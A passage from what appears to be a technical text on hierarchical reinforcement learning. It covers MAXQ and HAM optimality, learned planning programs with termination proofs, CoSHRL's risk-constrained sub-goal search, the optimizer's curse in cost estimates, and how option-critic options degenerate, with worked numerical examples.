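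Dietterich tested MAXQ on a harder version of Taxi. Each move slipped to one side 20% of the time, and the passenger changed destination with probability 0.3 soon after getting in. When each sub-task left out the facts irrelevant to it, MAXQ reached the best policy its hierarchy allowed after about 40,000 steps, and Q-learning took roughly twice as long to reach the same level. When every sub-task used the whole state, MAXQ learned more slowly than Q-learning. The curves are averages over 100 training runs, and Dietterich tuned the settings separately for each method.

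Q-learning later did better, because the hierarchy made the taxi slow to respond when the passenger changed destination. MAXQ could also reach the optimum if it gradually switched to reconsidering the whole hierarchy after every move. Like interrupting options, this lets the agent behave in ways that the hierarchy would otherwise exclude.

### The nearest exit and the best exit

A sub-task can do well by its own measure and still make the whole task worse. Suppose the robot has to leave a room with two exits on its way to a goal, and each move costs 1:

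| Exit | Moves to leave the room | Moves from there to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Other | 5 | 4 | 9 |

If "leave the room" gives both exits a local reward of 0, the robot compares −3 with −5 and takes the nearer one. The top-level task can only start "leave the room" and continue from wherever that subtask ends, so the robot makes 15 moves instead of 9.

This policy is recursively optimal, which means that each sub-task is solved as well as possible given the smaller sub-tasks it uses. It isn't hierarchically optimal, because the hierarchy also permits the nine-move route. MAXQ guarantees only recursive optimality, whereas HAMQ guarantees hierarchical optimality because the values of states outside the room affect the choices made inside it.

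The designer can correct the robot's choice by setting the local rewards to −12 and −4. The robot then compares −15 with −9 and takes the other exit. From this square, any pair of local rewards would work if the other exit's reward were more than 2 higher. From other squares the exits are at different distances, so a rough guess might still send the robot the wrong way. But the exact local rewards are the total reward for getting from each exit to the goal, which the agent was supposed to learn for itself.

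Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guessed values, solves the whole problem, replaces the guesses with the values it found, and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the problem repeatedly can take as long as solving it without a hierarchy. A simpler remedy for a room with two exits is to write one sub-task for each exit and let the top-level task choose between them by comparing −15 with −9 directly.

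The advantage of recursive optimality is that a sub-task that ignores its context can be reused in other contexts. The robot can learn "leave the room" once and use it for every delivery. Under HAMQ, the best exit depends on the destination, so the agent has to learn separate values for each destination. Whether the reuse is worth the longer routes depends on how much the exits differ. In Dietterich's tests on a 10-by-10 maze, MAXQ learned about three times as fast as Q-learning, but its final routes were about two moves longer on average.

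A badly chosen ending can also trap the agent in a loop. Suppose the robot enters the delivery room and starts a sub-task that ends when it reaches the delivery point or leaves the room, and both endings earn the same local reward. The doorway is closer, so the robot steps back out. The "Leave the room" sub-task then brings it in again, and the cycle repeats until the battery is empty. The log would show each sub-task ending successfully, although the parcel was still undelivered. Dietterich found mistakes like this easy to make. His usual precaution is to give every ending except the intended one a large penalty, such as −100.

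### How much the designer writes

| What the designer writes for each part | What the designer has to know | What learning can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A complete policy (an option) | Every step | The best way of combining the given behaviours |
| A partial policy (a HAM) | Which steps to fix and which to leave open | The best policy that the program allows |
| A termination condition and a local reward (MAXQ) | When the sub-task is over and how good each ending is | The best policy for each sub-task, given the smaller ones it uses |

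The guarantees in the last column are about reward, and they hold only in the limit of infinite training. Bounds on behaviour can hold from the first step, but the three designs bound different things. An option fixes the robot's route through a room, and a HAM fixes everything except the marked choices. A MAXQ sub-task restricts which actions the robot may use and where it may stop. For example, a sub-task for driving a taxi can prevent the taxi from putting its passenger down on the way. But a sub-task such as "go to doorway A" doesn't restrict the route, so a robot that may use all four moves can go through the stairwell unless the designer removes the moves that lead there or adds a shield.

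Some behaviours are also easier to specify as a series of steps than by the condition that ends them. One machine in Parr's maze takes one step back and five steps sideways, then stops wherever it is. A MAXQ sub-task has to end because of some change in the state of the world, so it would need an extra counter in the state to track the steps. Dietterich replaced this machine with a sub-task that tries to move at least one square back and three sideways.

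Dietterich's version of the whole maze program stored 52,043 values, compared with fewer than 16,704 for Q-learning and 4,300 for the HAM, because there was little that a sub-task could safely ignore. It still learned about ten times as fast as Q-learning. He couldn't tell whether it had reached even a recursively optimal policy.

### Learning the program as well

In Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026), *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*, the program itself is learned. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, writes one program for each type of planning problem. The actions in these problems have known and certain effects, so a planner can try a choice in its model and undo it if it fails. The planner makes its choices by searching at run time, rather than by using stored values as HAMQ does.

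The programs consist of rules that test features of the current state, such as how many objects still need moving. An ordinary rule has to lead to the goal whichever permitted outcome the planner picks, so the planner never reconsiders it. A "choose" rule offers several candidates, only one of which has to work. If a candidate fails, the planner goes back and tries the next.

The learned program for Peg Solitaire has five rules. In this game, a peg jumps over a neighbour into an empty hole, the neighbour comes off the board, and the player tries to finish with a single peg. In plain words, the rules are:

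1. If more than two pegs are left, choose a peg that can jump.
2. Choose a hole for it to land in.
3. Make the jump, which removes one peg.
4. End the move and return to rule 1.
5. If two pegs are left, make the last jump, into the hole that the goal requires.

A legal jump can make the rest of the board unsolvable, which is why the program needs to choose and backtrack.

The program can't run forever. Each pass through the loop applies rule 3, which lowers the number of pegs, and no rule raises it. Starting from 32 pegs, the planner can complete the loop at most 30 times. With four rules per pass and one final jump, no run exceeds 121 steps, whatever the planner chooses.

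Drexler and colleagues use software to look for this kind of argument in every program. The software checks that each loop contains a step whose progress nothing else in the loop can undo. The check depends only on how the rules can change the features, so one proof covers every problem of that type, however large. They call this property structural termination.

Their main theorem is that structural termination also limits the length of a run. Suppose a run came back to the same position in the program with the same feature values. Some feature would have changed in one direction during that loop and never in the other, so it couldn't have returned to its old value. No combination can therefore occur twice, and a run has fewer steps than there are combinations. If the program has $m$ operating modes, $b$ yes-or-no features and $c$ numerical features, that number is at most

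$$m \cdot 2^{b} \cdot p(n)^{c}$$

where $p(n)$ is the number of values that a numerical feature can take in a problem with $n$ objects. For a fixed program, this grows only polynomially with $n$. The planner can store just its current path, without a list of states it has visited, so its memory use is also polynomial.

The number of runs it has to try can grow exponentially with the number of choices. With ten choices between two candidates each, there are up to 2,047 sequences of choices, counting partial ones. With 30 choices, there are up to about 2.1 billion. The proof ensures that the search ends, but it may take far too long to be useful.

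The proof also does not ensure that the search succeeds, since a program that stopped immediately would pass the termination check and solve nothing. Drexler and colleagues therefore test each program on training problems, following every outcome of its ordinary rules and looking for at least one good candidate at each choice. A second language-model agent looks for solvable problems on which the program fails, and the first model revises the program. These tests show that the final program works on the training problems that the software could fully check, but they do not show that it works on larger ones. Training problems had at most 65 objects in all but two problem types, while test problems had up to 19,615.

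The learned programs solved 1,709 of 1,890 test problems. These are the results beside those of Levitron, the best overall of three standard planners in the comparison:

| Type of learned program | Test problems | Solved with the learned program | Solved by Levitron |
|---|---|---|---|
| No choose rules | 1,500 | 1,486 | 1,117 |
| With choose rules | 390 | 223 | 281 |

The advantage came from programs that left nothing to search. When the programs contained choices, Levitron did better overall, although results varied widely. On one set of woodworking problems, the learned program solved all 30 and Levitron solved 16. On a set from Sokoban, a box-pushing game, the learned program solved 3 and Levitron solved 27. The learned programs also benefited from work done beforehand, since each took between a few minutes and 11 hours to produce and cost roughly $1 to $73 in model use.

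Some problems cannot be solved by any program that passes the check. Moving a tower of $d$ disks in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle takes at least $2^d - 1$ moves, which exceeds any polynomial limit once $d$ is large enough.

A plan that the planner returns will reach the goal if the action descriptions are accurate. A report that no plan exists is less reliable, because the program may never have offered the right candidate.

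### Reading the program and testing the choices

A person can find mistakes in a program before the robot runs it. The `go` machine above breaks the doorway rule, because it lets the robot wait whenever something blocks its way, even in a doorway. The programmer could have the robot step back instead of waiting when it is in a doorway.

How easily a reader can follow a program depends on its size. Drexler and colleagues' shortest program has two rules, and most people could follow their five-rule program for Peg Solitaire. Their longest, for Sokoban, has 182 rules, 125 modes and 50 choose rules. It is just as open to inspection in principle, but few readers could predict what it will do.

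The program `go` allows the robot to wait or step round a trolley, but the robot chooses between them using learned values, so an engineer can't tell from even a short program like this which branch a trained robot will take. A bound has to hold whatever the robot has learned, so an engineer checking a safety rule should ignore these values and test every branch at every choice point.

To find out whether the robot chooses well, the engineer has to test the learned values. One way is to force each branch many times from the same choice point and compare the average return with the robot's estimate. Suppose the robot values waiting at 0.60 and stepping round at 0.55, but in tests waiting averages only 0.40 because people now leave their trolleys for longer. The program is still correct, but the robot needs to relearn that choice.

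The choice points that the robot rarely reached in training should come first, because their values are based on the least experience. In Dietterich's Taxi example, the taxi usually starts Put during training on the square where it has just picked up the passenger, so it learns little about the value of starting Put anywhere except on the four marked squares. This does no harm while the taxi finishes every sub-task it starts. But if it switches after training to reconsidering after every move, it has to rely on those values all over the grid, and according to Dietterich it performs badly.

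## Searching over named sub-goals under a cost limit

An engineer can choose which places the delivery robot's plans may include, and limit the total cost of a route, without writing any of the robot's movements. These places are sub-goals, states that the planner can set for the robot to reach while carrying out its task. The planner searches over sequences such as "doorway A, doorway B, delivery point", and a learned controller picks the moves from each sub-goal to the next. The controller also gives the planner estimates of each leg's reward and cost. The planner adds these up and returns the best route whose total cost is within the limit, which might be 60 units of battery.

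### Learning what a leg costs

Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2023) built a system of this kind, CoSHRL, in *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. One of their motivating examples is a cleaning robot that must avoid stairs and keep enough charge to return to its dock.

The controller trains on randomly chosen pairs of nearby points. It receives a reward of −1 for each step, so the value it learns for a pair, with the sign reversed, estimates the number of steps between the points. The controller ignores cost when it chooses its moves, but the system also learns to estimate the cost of its trips, as a probability for each of a fixed set of possible totals. An average alone wouldn't be enough, because an electric car that has enough charge on average can still run out on some trips.

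CoSHRL can place the limit on the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of runs. With $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary average. Suppose a leg costs the robot 10 units 90% of the time and 20 units otherwise. Two such legs in a row have these totals:

| Total cost | Probability |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.18 |
| 40 | 0.01 |

The average is 22. The worst 10% of runs consist of the 1% that cost 40 and another 9% that cost 30, so

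$$\text{CVaR}_{0.1} = \frac{0.01 \times 40 + 0.09 \times 30}{0.1} = 31$$

With a limit of 25, the route passes on its average and fails on its CVaR.

This way of combining the legs, called convolution, treats their costs as independent. If a wet floor slows both legs on the same days, the total is 40 on one day in ten and the true CVaR is 40, but the planner would still calculate 31.

### Discarding routes over the limit

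The upper search grows a tree of routes outwards from the start. In each round, it samples a new point near the tree and considers connecting it to each of the tree's nearby points. For each possible connection, it combines the cost distribution of the new leg with those of all the legs back to the start, and rejects the connection if the CVaR of the total is over the limit. Of the remaining connections, it keeps the one that gives the shortest route. It then checks whether the new point offers a shorter permitted route to any of its neighbours.

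Lu and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the search finds the best permitted route with probability 1 as the number of sampled points grows. If the search stops early, any route it returns is within the limit. Both results apply to the learned costs, so they don't cover a route whose costs the controller has misjudged.

Because the limit enters only in the search, an operator can lower it from 60 to 40 without retraining the controller.

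The main test was a maze with hazardous areas in two rooms, where each step in a hazard added 1 to the cost. With limits of 4, 7 and 10, nearly every run reached the goal, and 4%, 6% and 6% of runs went over the limit. Two methods that train a single policy under a cost constraint almost never reached the goal. In another maze, where the agent had only a first-person camera view, it succeeded in over 95% of runs and exceeded limits of 0, 4 and 8 in 2%, 4% and 5% of them.

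Lu and colleagues also made the hazards random, so that each step cost 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The limit was 10:

| Share of worst runs that the limit applied to | Average cost of that share | Runs over the limit | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.47 | 16% | 47.8 |
| 50% | 9.20 | 11% | 48.6 |
| 10% | 12.11 | 7% | 48.6 |

A planner with no cost limit exceeded a cost of 10 in 30.5% of runs, so the restriction helped. But in the strictest setting, the worst tenth of runs had an average cost of 12.11, above the limit the search was supposed to enforce. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the cost network, which rounds costs to fixed values and cuts off rare high totals.

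### What later systems changed

The planner in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Parimi and Williams, 2025) plans routes for several agents that navigate by camera. It deletes every leg whose estimated cost is above a cutoff and searches what remains. On the hardest problems in one indoor scene, with ten agents, the cutoff reduced the average total cost from 27.4 to 13.9 and raised the success rate from 62% to 92%, compared with the same kind of planner without it. The planner doesn't limit the total cost of a route, so small costs can still add up, as they do under a shield's threshold for single moves.

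The cost estimates also come from a controller trained only to reach its goals, while a version with extra safety training carries out the plan. The safer version should run into fewer hazards than estimated. It may also take longer detours, so estimates of battery use made the same way could be too low.

*Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (Parimi and Williams, 2025) also uses a whole-route limit, in this case a single risk budget that a team of agents shares. It keeps risky legs available because deleting them can make a mission impossible even when its total risk would be acceptable.

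A search like this has to keep more than one route to the same place. Suppose the quick route to doorway B takes 12 moves, 8 of them on wet floor, and a longer route takes 16 moves, 2 of them on wet floor. The last leg, from B to the goal, adds 4 moves on wet floor, and the limit is 10 such moves in total. The total is 12 by the quick route and 6 by the longer one, so a planner that kept only the quickest route to B would find no permitted route to the goal. Parimi and Williams therefore discard a route to a place only if another route there is at least as short and at least as safe. CoSHRL keeps a single route to each sampled point, which would matter more if a person had named only a few places.

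If an agent can't find a route within its share of the budget, the planner either transfers some allowance from the other agents or sets how heavily each agent's search weights risk against distance. With the tightest possible budget, the transfer method, which is the simpler of the two, solved about three quarters of the problems, and with slightly more room it solved nearly all of them. Fixed equal shares solved none. Parimi and Williams define a route's risk as the sum of its learned estimates, so their risk figures show that the planner stayed within budget according to those estimates, but don't test whether the estimates are accurate.

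Two systems change this design in different ways. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, replace the upper search with a learned policy that proposes one sub-goal at a time. In training, the cost limit becomes a penalty whose weight rises while the predicted cost is over the limit. They report that the trained agents consistently met their safety budget, but a person has no complete route to check beforehand, and a new limit would presumably require more training. *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (2026) keeps the search, running it on a graph with the unsafe connections removed, and uses a generative model to fill in the short stretches between points. Its predecessors steered a long path away from hazards while generating it, which could produce movements the robot couldn't make.

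### Sub-goals with names

None of this is enough to make a plan readable, because CoSHRL's sub-goals are sampled points without names, and in the camera maze each one is an image. A person could still plot them on a map.

Some earlier systems started from sub-goals that a person had named. *SDRL* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) applied symbolic planning to the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to fetch a key and open a door. A person listed six locations, such as "lower left ladder" and "key", and wrote rules for how moving between them changes the situation. Purpose-built software recognised the locations on the screen. The system used the rules to derive 13 sub-tasks, such as going from the lower left ladder to the key when the player does not already have it, and trained a controller for each.

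A sub-task received a penalty if its controller succeeded in fewer than 90% of its last 100 attempts, so the planner learned to avoid it. One controller reached a 90% success rate and later fell back to zero, and the planner dropped that sub-task. The final plan used seven sub-tasks and collected both rewards, for 400 points, after about 1.5 million training samples. An earlier hierarchical method couldn't reliably collect both rewards after 2.5 million samples.

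*Towards an Interpretable Hierarchical Agent Framework using Semantic Goals* (Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues, 2022) uses true-or-false statements to describe a robot arm's sub-goals, such as whether the arm is holding a block or two blocks are close together. A standard planner turns a goal into steps like "pick red" and "put red in bin", and a person can add or reorder steps before the arm moves. The system succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts on each of eight tasks. A single-level agent with the same kind of goals succeeded in 30% or less on seven of them.

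That agent completed 80% of its attempts at moving two blocks apart, but it had learned to do so by knocking one off the table. The goal counted as achieved because "not close together" was true afterwards. As with the ending of a MAXQ sub-task, a person can learn from a readable name what should be true at the end of a leg, but very little about how the controller will get there.

A sub-goal's name can also depend on what happened earlier. In *Leveraging Symbolic Planning Models in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Illanes, Yan and colleagues use a symbolic plan to rule out any behaviour that wouldn't advance the plan. In their office example, "deliver coffee" and "visit the office" run the same controller. They differ in whether the robot has been to the coffee machine since its last visit to the office, so an observer needs to know the history as well as the current sub-goal.

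These papers assert that their agents' plans are readable, but neither asked people to read a plan and predict what the agent would do. Lyu and colleagues call interpretability "a qualitative metric" and illustrate it with figures of the learning process. Prakash and colleagues call their framework "very interpretable" and leave work with human subjects for later. The claim is plausible for a seven-step plan with names like "key" and "right door", but nobody has shown how much such names help, or how long a plan can get before they stop helping.

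### Why the chosen route tends to be underestimated

Suppose the robot has to make a round of several deliveries on one charge, and the planner finds a route with an estimated cost of 55 units. The limit is 60, so the route passes. If the true cost is 15% above the estimate, the robot needs

$$55 \times 1.15 = 63.25$$

units, and it stops a few squares short of the end.

An error in this direction is more likely in a route that a search has chosen than in one picked at random. Suppose that every available route really costs 63 units, so none of them fits. The estimates are correct on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 4 units. The planner picks the route with the lowest estimate:

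| Routes compared | Average estimate for the chosen route | Chance that it passes the limit of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.0 | 23% |
| 2 | 60.7 | 40% |
| 10 | 56.8 | 92% |
| 100 | 53.0 | Over 99.9% |

The estimates are no worse in the last row than in the first. The planner just has more chances to find one that is too low. In general, if route $i$ has true cost $C_i$ and an estimate $\hat{C}_i$ that is correct on average, then

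$$E\left[\min_i \hat{C}_i\right] \le \min_i C_i$$

because the lowest estimate can never be higher than the estimate for any particular route. Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006, and *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias for data-driven decisions in general. Real routes share legs, so their errors are partly shared too and the effect is weaker than in the table.

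It also occurs when the planner ranks routes by speed and uses cost only as a filter. The only over-limit routes that pass the filter are those whose cost was underestimated. These are often fast, because cutting through a hazard saves time, so the planner tends to choose them.

CVaR doesn't solve this problem. It allows for the variation in cost that the controller has learned about, but if the whole learned distribution is too low, its CVaR will be too low as well.

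Lucky training data can cause a similar mistake. Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn only from recorded runs. One of their mazes has two holes that each send the agent to one of three exits at random, and an exit can leave it unable to reach the goal. A few lucky recordings can make a hole look like a dependable short cut. Their planner places sub-goals where the recorded futures diverge and judges a leg by all the places it might lead to. If the goal is unreachable from one of those places, the planner removes the leg or gives it a very high cost. They report the largest improvements on long, highly random tasks.

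### Names, spacing, margin and replanning

People should name the sub-goals so that the plan is readable, and each name needs a test that software can apply to a log. "At doorway A" is easy to test from the robot's position. A test that uses camera images is itself a learned component, and if it mistakes one doorway for another, the displayed plan will be wrong.

The spacing between sub-goals affects both how accurate the planner's estimates are and how freely it can choose a plan. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, a 2026 paper on planning with learned models, keeps consecutive sub-goals within a set number of steps so that the lower level can reach each one from the last. In aircraft routing, *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning and Search for Flight Trajectory Planning* (2025) warns that widely spaced waypoints make the planner's cost estimates very inaccurate, and that badly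 chosen ones restrict the route too much. It instead uses a learned planner to find a rough path, then runs an exact search only within a corridor around that path.

Doorways work as well for the delivery robot's sub-goals as they did for its options, because they don't rule out any useful route. A compulsory point in the middle of a room could force a detour. Naming all 100 squares as sub-goals would avoid that, but the plans would be harder to read. The planner would also have far more routes to compare, and so more chances to pick one whose cost it has underestimated.

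The engineer should set the margin from test runs of routes that the planner chose. In the example above, random routes would have an average error of zero in tests, but the best of ten routes is underestimated by about 6 units. If chosen routes typically cost 15% more than estimated, the planner should accept estimates only up to $60/1.15$, or about 52 units, which rules out the 55-unit route. This corrects only the average error, so about half the routes with estimates near the ceiling might still go over the limit. If 95% of test runs cost no more than 1.25 times their estimates, a ceiling of 48 units is safer, but the planner would refuse some rounds that the robot could have finished.

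*Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about choosing between options tested in randomised experiments, finds that the best correction depends on whether the aim is to pick a good option or to estimate the chosen option's value. Uncorrected estimates work well for picking, but a cost limit depends on the size of the estimate, so it needs the correction.

A margin can still be too small, so the robot should compare its real costs with the plan as it goes. Suppose the 55-unit round has five legs estimated at 11 units each, and each really takes 12.65:

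| Legs completed | Battery left | Original estimate for the rest | Estimate raised by 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.35 | 44 | 50.60 |
| 2 | 34.70 | 33 | 37.95 |
| 3 | 22.05 | 22 | 25.30 |
| 4 | 9.40 | 11 | 12.65 |

If the robot keeps using the original estimates, the round appears to fit within the limit until only one leg is left. Scaling the estimates by what it has actually used lets it detect the shortfall after the first leg, when it could still drop a delivery. One slow leg may be bad luck, so an engineer might wait for two.

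*HiMAP-Travel* (2026) describes a trip planner in which language-model agents share a total budget. It rewards an agent for detecting a problem such as overspending within its first five tool calls. The coordinator can then divide the budget again, but it receives a small penalty for each round of bargaining so that it doesn't replan constantly. Every doorway is a natural place for the robot to check for such problems. Each new plan also comes from a new search that favours low estimates, so the margin has to apply to it too.

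## When learned options stop being useful units

Doorways make good stopping points for the delivery robot, and anyone can find them on a floor plan. In a task without such a plan, an engineer may not know where an option should end, so researchers have tried to let the agent learn this from its reward. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) describes a widely used method in which the engineer sets only the number of options. The agent learns each option's policy, its termination condition and the policy that chooses between options.

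On a four-room grid, their agent learned about as fast as agents that used only primitive moves. When the researchers moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, the agent with options recovered faster on average over 350 runs. Its options tended to end near the doorways, although nobody had told it that doorways mattered. A person could name options like these after training and read the agent's plans almost as if someone had written them by hand. Often, though, learned options shrink, one option takes over the whole task, or several become copies of each other.

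### Why options shrink to one step

Suppose the agent is running option $o$ and arrives in state $s'$. It ends the option there with probability $\beta_o(s')$ and chooses again, or else carries on. The value of arriving is therefore

$$U(o,s') = (1-\beta_o(s'))\,Q(s',o) + \beta_o(s')\,V(s')$$

where $Q(s',o)$ is the value of carrying on and $V(s')$ the value of choosing again.

Option-critic trains an option's policy by making moves more likely if high returns follow them. These are returns on the whole task, so an option has no goal of its own. It trains the termination probability by following the slope of $U$, which at this state is

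$$\frac{\partial U(o,s')}{\partial \beta_o(s')} = V(s') - Q(s',o)$$

If choosing again is worth more than continuing the current option, the agent becomes more likely to end the option in that state. Bacon and colleagues point out that this is a gradual version of interrupting an option. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), which draws on option-critic, describes the opposite case, in which continuing is worth more and the update makes the option last longer.

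The opposite case hardly ever occurs. If the agent always picks the option with the highest value, then

$$V(s') = \max_{o'} Q(s',o') \ge Q(s',o)$$

and the slope is never negative. Training can raise the probability of stopping or leave it alone, but it can't lower it.

Suppose the robot is crossing a room with option 1, which it values at 0.62, and it values the next best option at 0.61. The slope is zero, so the probability of stopping doesn't change. On a later visit, the estimates have drifted to 0.61 for option 1 and 0.62 for the other. The slope is now 0.01, and the probability of stopping rises a little. When the estimates drift back, the slope returns to zero, but the probability doesn't fall back. Over thousands of visits, small errors like this push it towards 1.

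Exploration slightly weakens the effect. Bacon and colleagues' agents sometimes pick an option at random, so the value of choosing again, $V$, is a little less than the value of the best option. With four options worth 0.62, 0.61, 0.61 and 0.60 and a random choice 10% of the time, $V$ is 0.619. The best option gets a push of 0.001 towards continuing, and an option worth 0.61 gets a push of 0.009 towards stopping.

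The task reward doesn't prevent this. An agent that ends its option after every move loses no reward, because it can pick the same option again. Primitive actions are also enough to solve any Markov decision process optimally, so *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) says that options trained only for return will tend to disappear in the long run. When each option lasts one move, the robot's 18-move route becomes a list of 18 option choices. This list is as long as the list of moves and harder to read, because "option 3" means less to a person than "north".

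### One option for everything, and options that act alike

*Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) lists two more failures: one option may learn the whole task and dominate the others, or several may become very similar.

Option-critic's update rules may lead one option to take over while others go unused, because they weight each option's training by how often the agent uses it. An option that does slightly better early on gets picked more, so it gets more practice and improves further, while an option the agent never picks gets no training. The displayed plan then consists of "option 2" from start to finish, and a reader can't tell whether the robot is heading for doorway A or the stairwell.

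Options become copies of one another because they all learn from the same reward and can start in any state. The best move from a given square is the same whichever option is running, so with enough training the options tend to produce the same moves. A switch from option 1 to option 4 then looks like a decision in the log but doesn't change where the robot goes. If the planner searches over the options, it also uses simulations to compare identical behaviours.

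### What degeneration looks like in a log

Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, show how to detect shrinking and takeover. They trained option-critic with four options on a simulated robot that had to cross a four-room maze. They varied a penalty on ending an option from 0 to 0.10, with five runs at each setting, and stopped training at about 500,000 steps if the robot hadn't settled on a route by then. These are some of the averages:

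| Penalty for ending an option | Steps of training to converge | Average option length | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91,826 | 1.0 | 31.4 |
| 0.01 | 112,610 | 5.0 | 32.0 |
| 0.05 | 239,665 | 8.7 | 33.8 |
| 0.08 | 500,579 | 45.3 | 50.4 |
| 0.10 | 500,336 | 33.4 | 41.8 |

With no penalty, options lasted about one step. With a penalty of 0.08, a single option lasted for about 90% of the path. An engineer can therefore detect both failures by comparing the average option length with the length of the whole path.

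The first failure doesn't show up in task performance. The agent with one-step options learned fastest, and its path was among the shortest in the study. Someone who judged it by reward alone would keep it, even though its options were useless as units of a plan.

The average option length can understate how long an agent keeps following the same option. Johnson and Weitzenfeld noticed that the agent with no penalty sometimes ended an option and then picked the same one again. A log should therefore count switches to a different option separately from endings.

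Neither count detects copies, but an engineer can find them by running two options from the same squares and comparing their moves and end squares. If options 1 and 4 choose the same move on 95 of the robot's 100 squares, they should probably be one option in the plan.

A person could avoid the problem of length by fixing where options end, which the study also tested. When options ended only at the doorways and the goal, the agent took 350,398 steps to converge, compared with 163,815 when it learned its own endings, and its final path was 43.4 steps instead of 32.4. Johnson and Weitzenfeld attribute this to exploration, because an agent that switches options less often tries fewer alternatives. They don't claim that the learned endings were better sub-goals. The agent in this test still had to learn how to reach each doorway, so the result is weak evidence about options that someone has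 written and tested in full.

### Charging for a switch

The usual remedy for shrinking is a deliberation cost, which *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) derives as a charge for switching. If the cost is $\eta$, the slope becomes

$$V(s') - Q(s',o) - \eta$$

With a cost of 0.02, the robot's drifting estimates no longer matter, because a gap of 0.01 now gives a slope of −0.01 and the option becomes less likely to stop. In the earlier example of the closed door, choosing again is worth 0.05 more than carrying on, so the slope is still positive and the robot learns to turn back. With a cost of 0.10, it would learn to walk on to the closed door.

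The penalty worked in the navigation experiments, but the results show that its useful range can be narrow. A penalty of 0.01 produced five-step options with a modest increase in training, while 0.08 produced one option that was used for nearly everything. The right value also depends on the reward. If the reward for a delivery in the shop were 10 instead of 1, every gap between option values would be ten times as large, and a penalty of 0.02 would have much less effect.

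Klissarov and colleagues list how to choose this cost for a given environment as an open question. A later proposal lowers the cost as an option lasts longer. In *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026) object that how long an option lasts doesn't show whether it is still the best choice, and that such a cost may favour a long option even when the agent should switch.

They set the cost from the values themselves. It equals the gap between the current option and the best alternative if the current one is ahead, and zero otherwise:

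$$C(s,o) = \max\left\{0,\; Q(s,o) - \max_{o' \ne o} Q(s,o')\right\}$$

If the robot's current option is worth 0.60 and the best alternative 0.55, the penalty for switching is the difference, 0.05. Once the door closes and the alternative is worth more, the penalty is zero. The agent can't learn this penalty by maximising its return, because a penalty can only lower the return, so the best value would always be zero. Ammoura and colleagues therefore train a separate estimate to match the difference.

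They tested this on Pinball, a task of steering a ball past obstacles to a target, and moved the target after 250 episodes. In the first ten episodes after the move, agents with the new cost succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for a fixed cost, averaged over ten runs of each. The result is promising for tasks that change, but they leave open whether training always converges, because the cost and the option values depend on each other.

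The formula also doesn't guard against duplicate options. If two options are identical, the gap between them is zero, so switching between them loses nothing, and small errors can push both towards stopping at every step.

### Making options differ, or fixing their length

*Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* adds a reward for options that behave differently from each other and a new rule for when an option ends. It reports better exploration on several simulated control tasks. A common alternative is to reward each option for acting more randomly, but this is less effective at preventing near-duplicate options, because two options can be equally random and still do much the same thing.

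Klissarov and colleagues describe a family of methods that reward difference more directly. In one called *Diversity Is All You Need*, a second network looks at the state and guesses which skill is running. A skill $z$ earns

$$r_z(s) = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the network gives to the right answer and $p(z)$ is the chance of that skill being chosen. With four equally likely skills, a skill that the network recognises with 90% confidence earns $\log(0.9/0.25)$, or about 1.28. If it has one perfect copy, the network can do no better than 50% on average, and the reward falls to about 0.69. If all four are the same, it is zero.

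Skills can differ without being useful, however. The robot could earn the full reward by learning to stand in four corners of one room. Klissarov and colleagues note that skills from these methods often cover only a small area and depend on the states seen in training. Some also have unpredictable effects, which makes them hard to chain into a plan. A later method, *Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills*, therefore rewards skills whose results a learned model can predict. Another approach trains options to end in as few places as possible, which should make them easier to name.

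Most of these methods also run each skill for a fixed number of steps. A five-step skill can't shrink to one step or grow to cover the whole task, although the agent can still pick the same skill every time. But the skill also stops after five steps regardless of where the robot is. The robot needs five moves to reach doorway A and seven more to reach B, so its second five-step skill would stop two squares short of B, in the middle of a room.

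Fixing options at too short a length can also slow learning. When Johnson and Weitzenfeld made every option end after one step, the robot needed 172,864 steps to converge, compared with 118,490 when it learned when to end them. This seems to conflict with their other test, where the robot converged fastest when it learned endings with no penalty, even though those options also lasted one step. The options may have been longer earlier in training, when longer options would have helped most, but the final averages don't show whether they were.

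According to Klissarov and colleagues, option degeneration still has no general solution. Until there is one, an engineer has to check the options after every training run, and again if the agent keeps learning.

### Penalising unpredictable outcomes

A learned option can have a sensible length and still do something dangerous. Jain and colleagues made an early attempt to train safer ones with their penalty on variance, which they build into option-critic's objective:

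$$Q(s_0,o_0) - \psi\,E\left[\delta^2\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the agent's value estimate and a new estimate made one step later. Once training has settled, the remaining difference comes from randomness in the rewards and in the results of moves. The weight $\psi$ sets how strongly the agent avoids this randomness.

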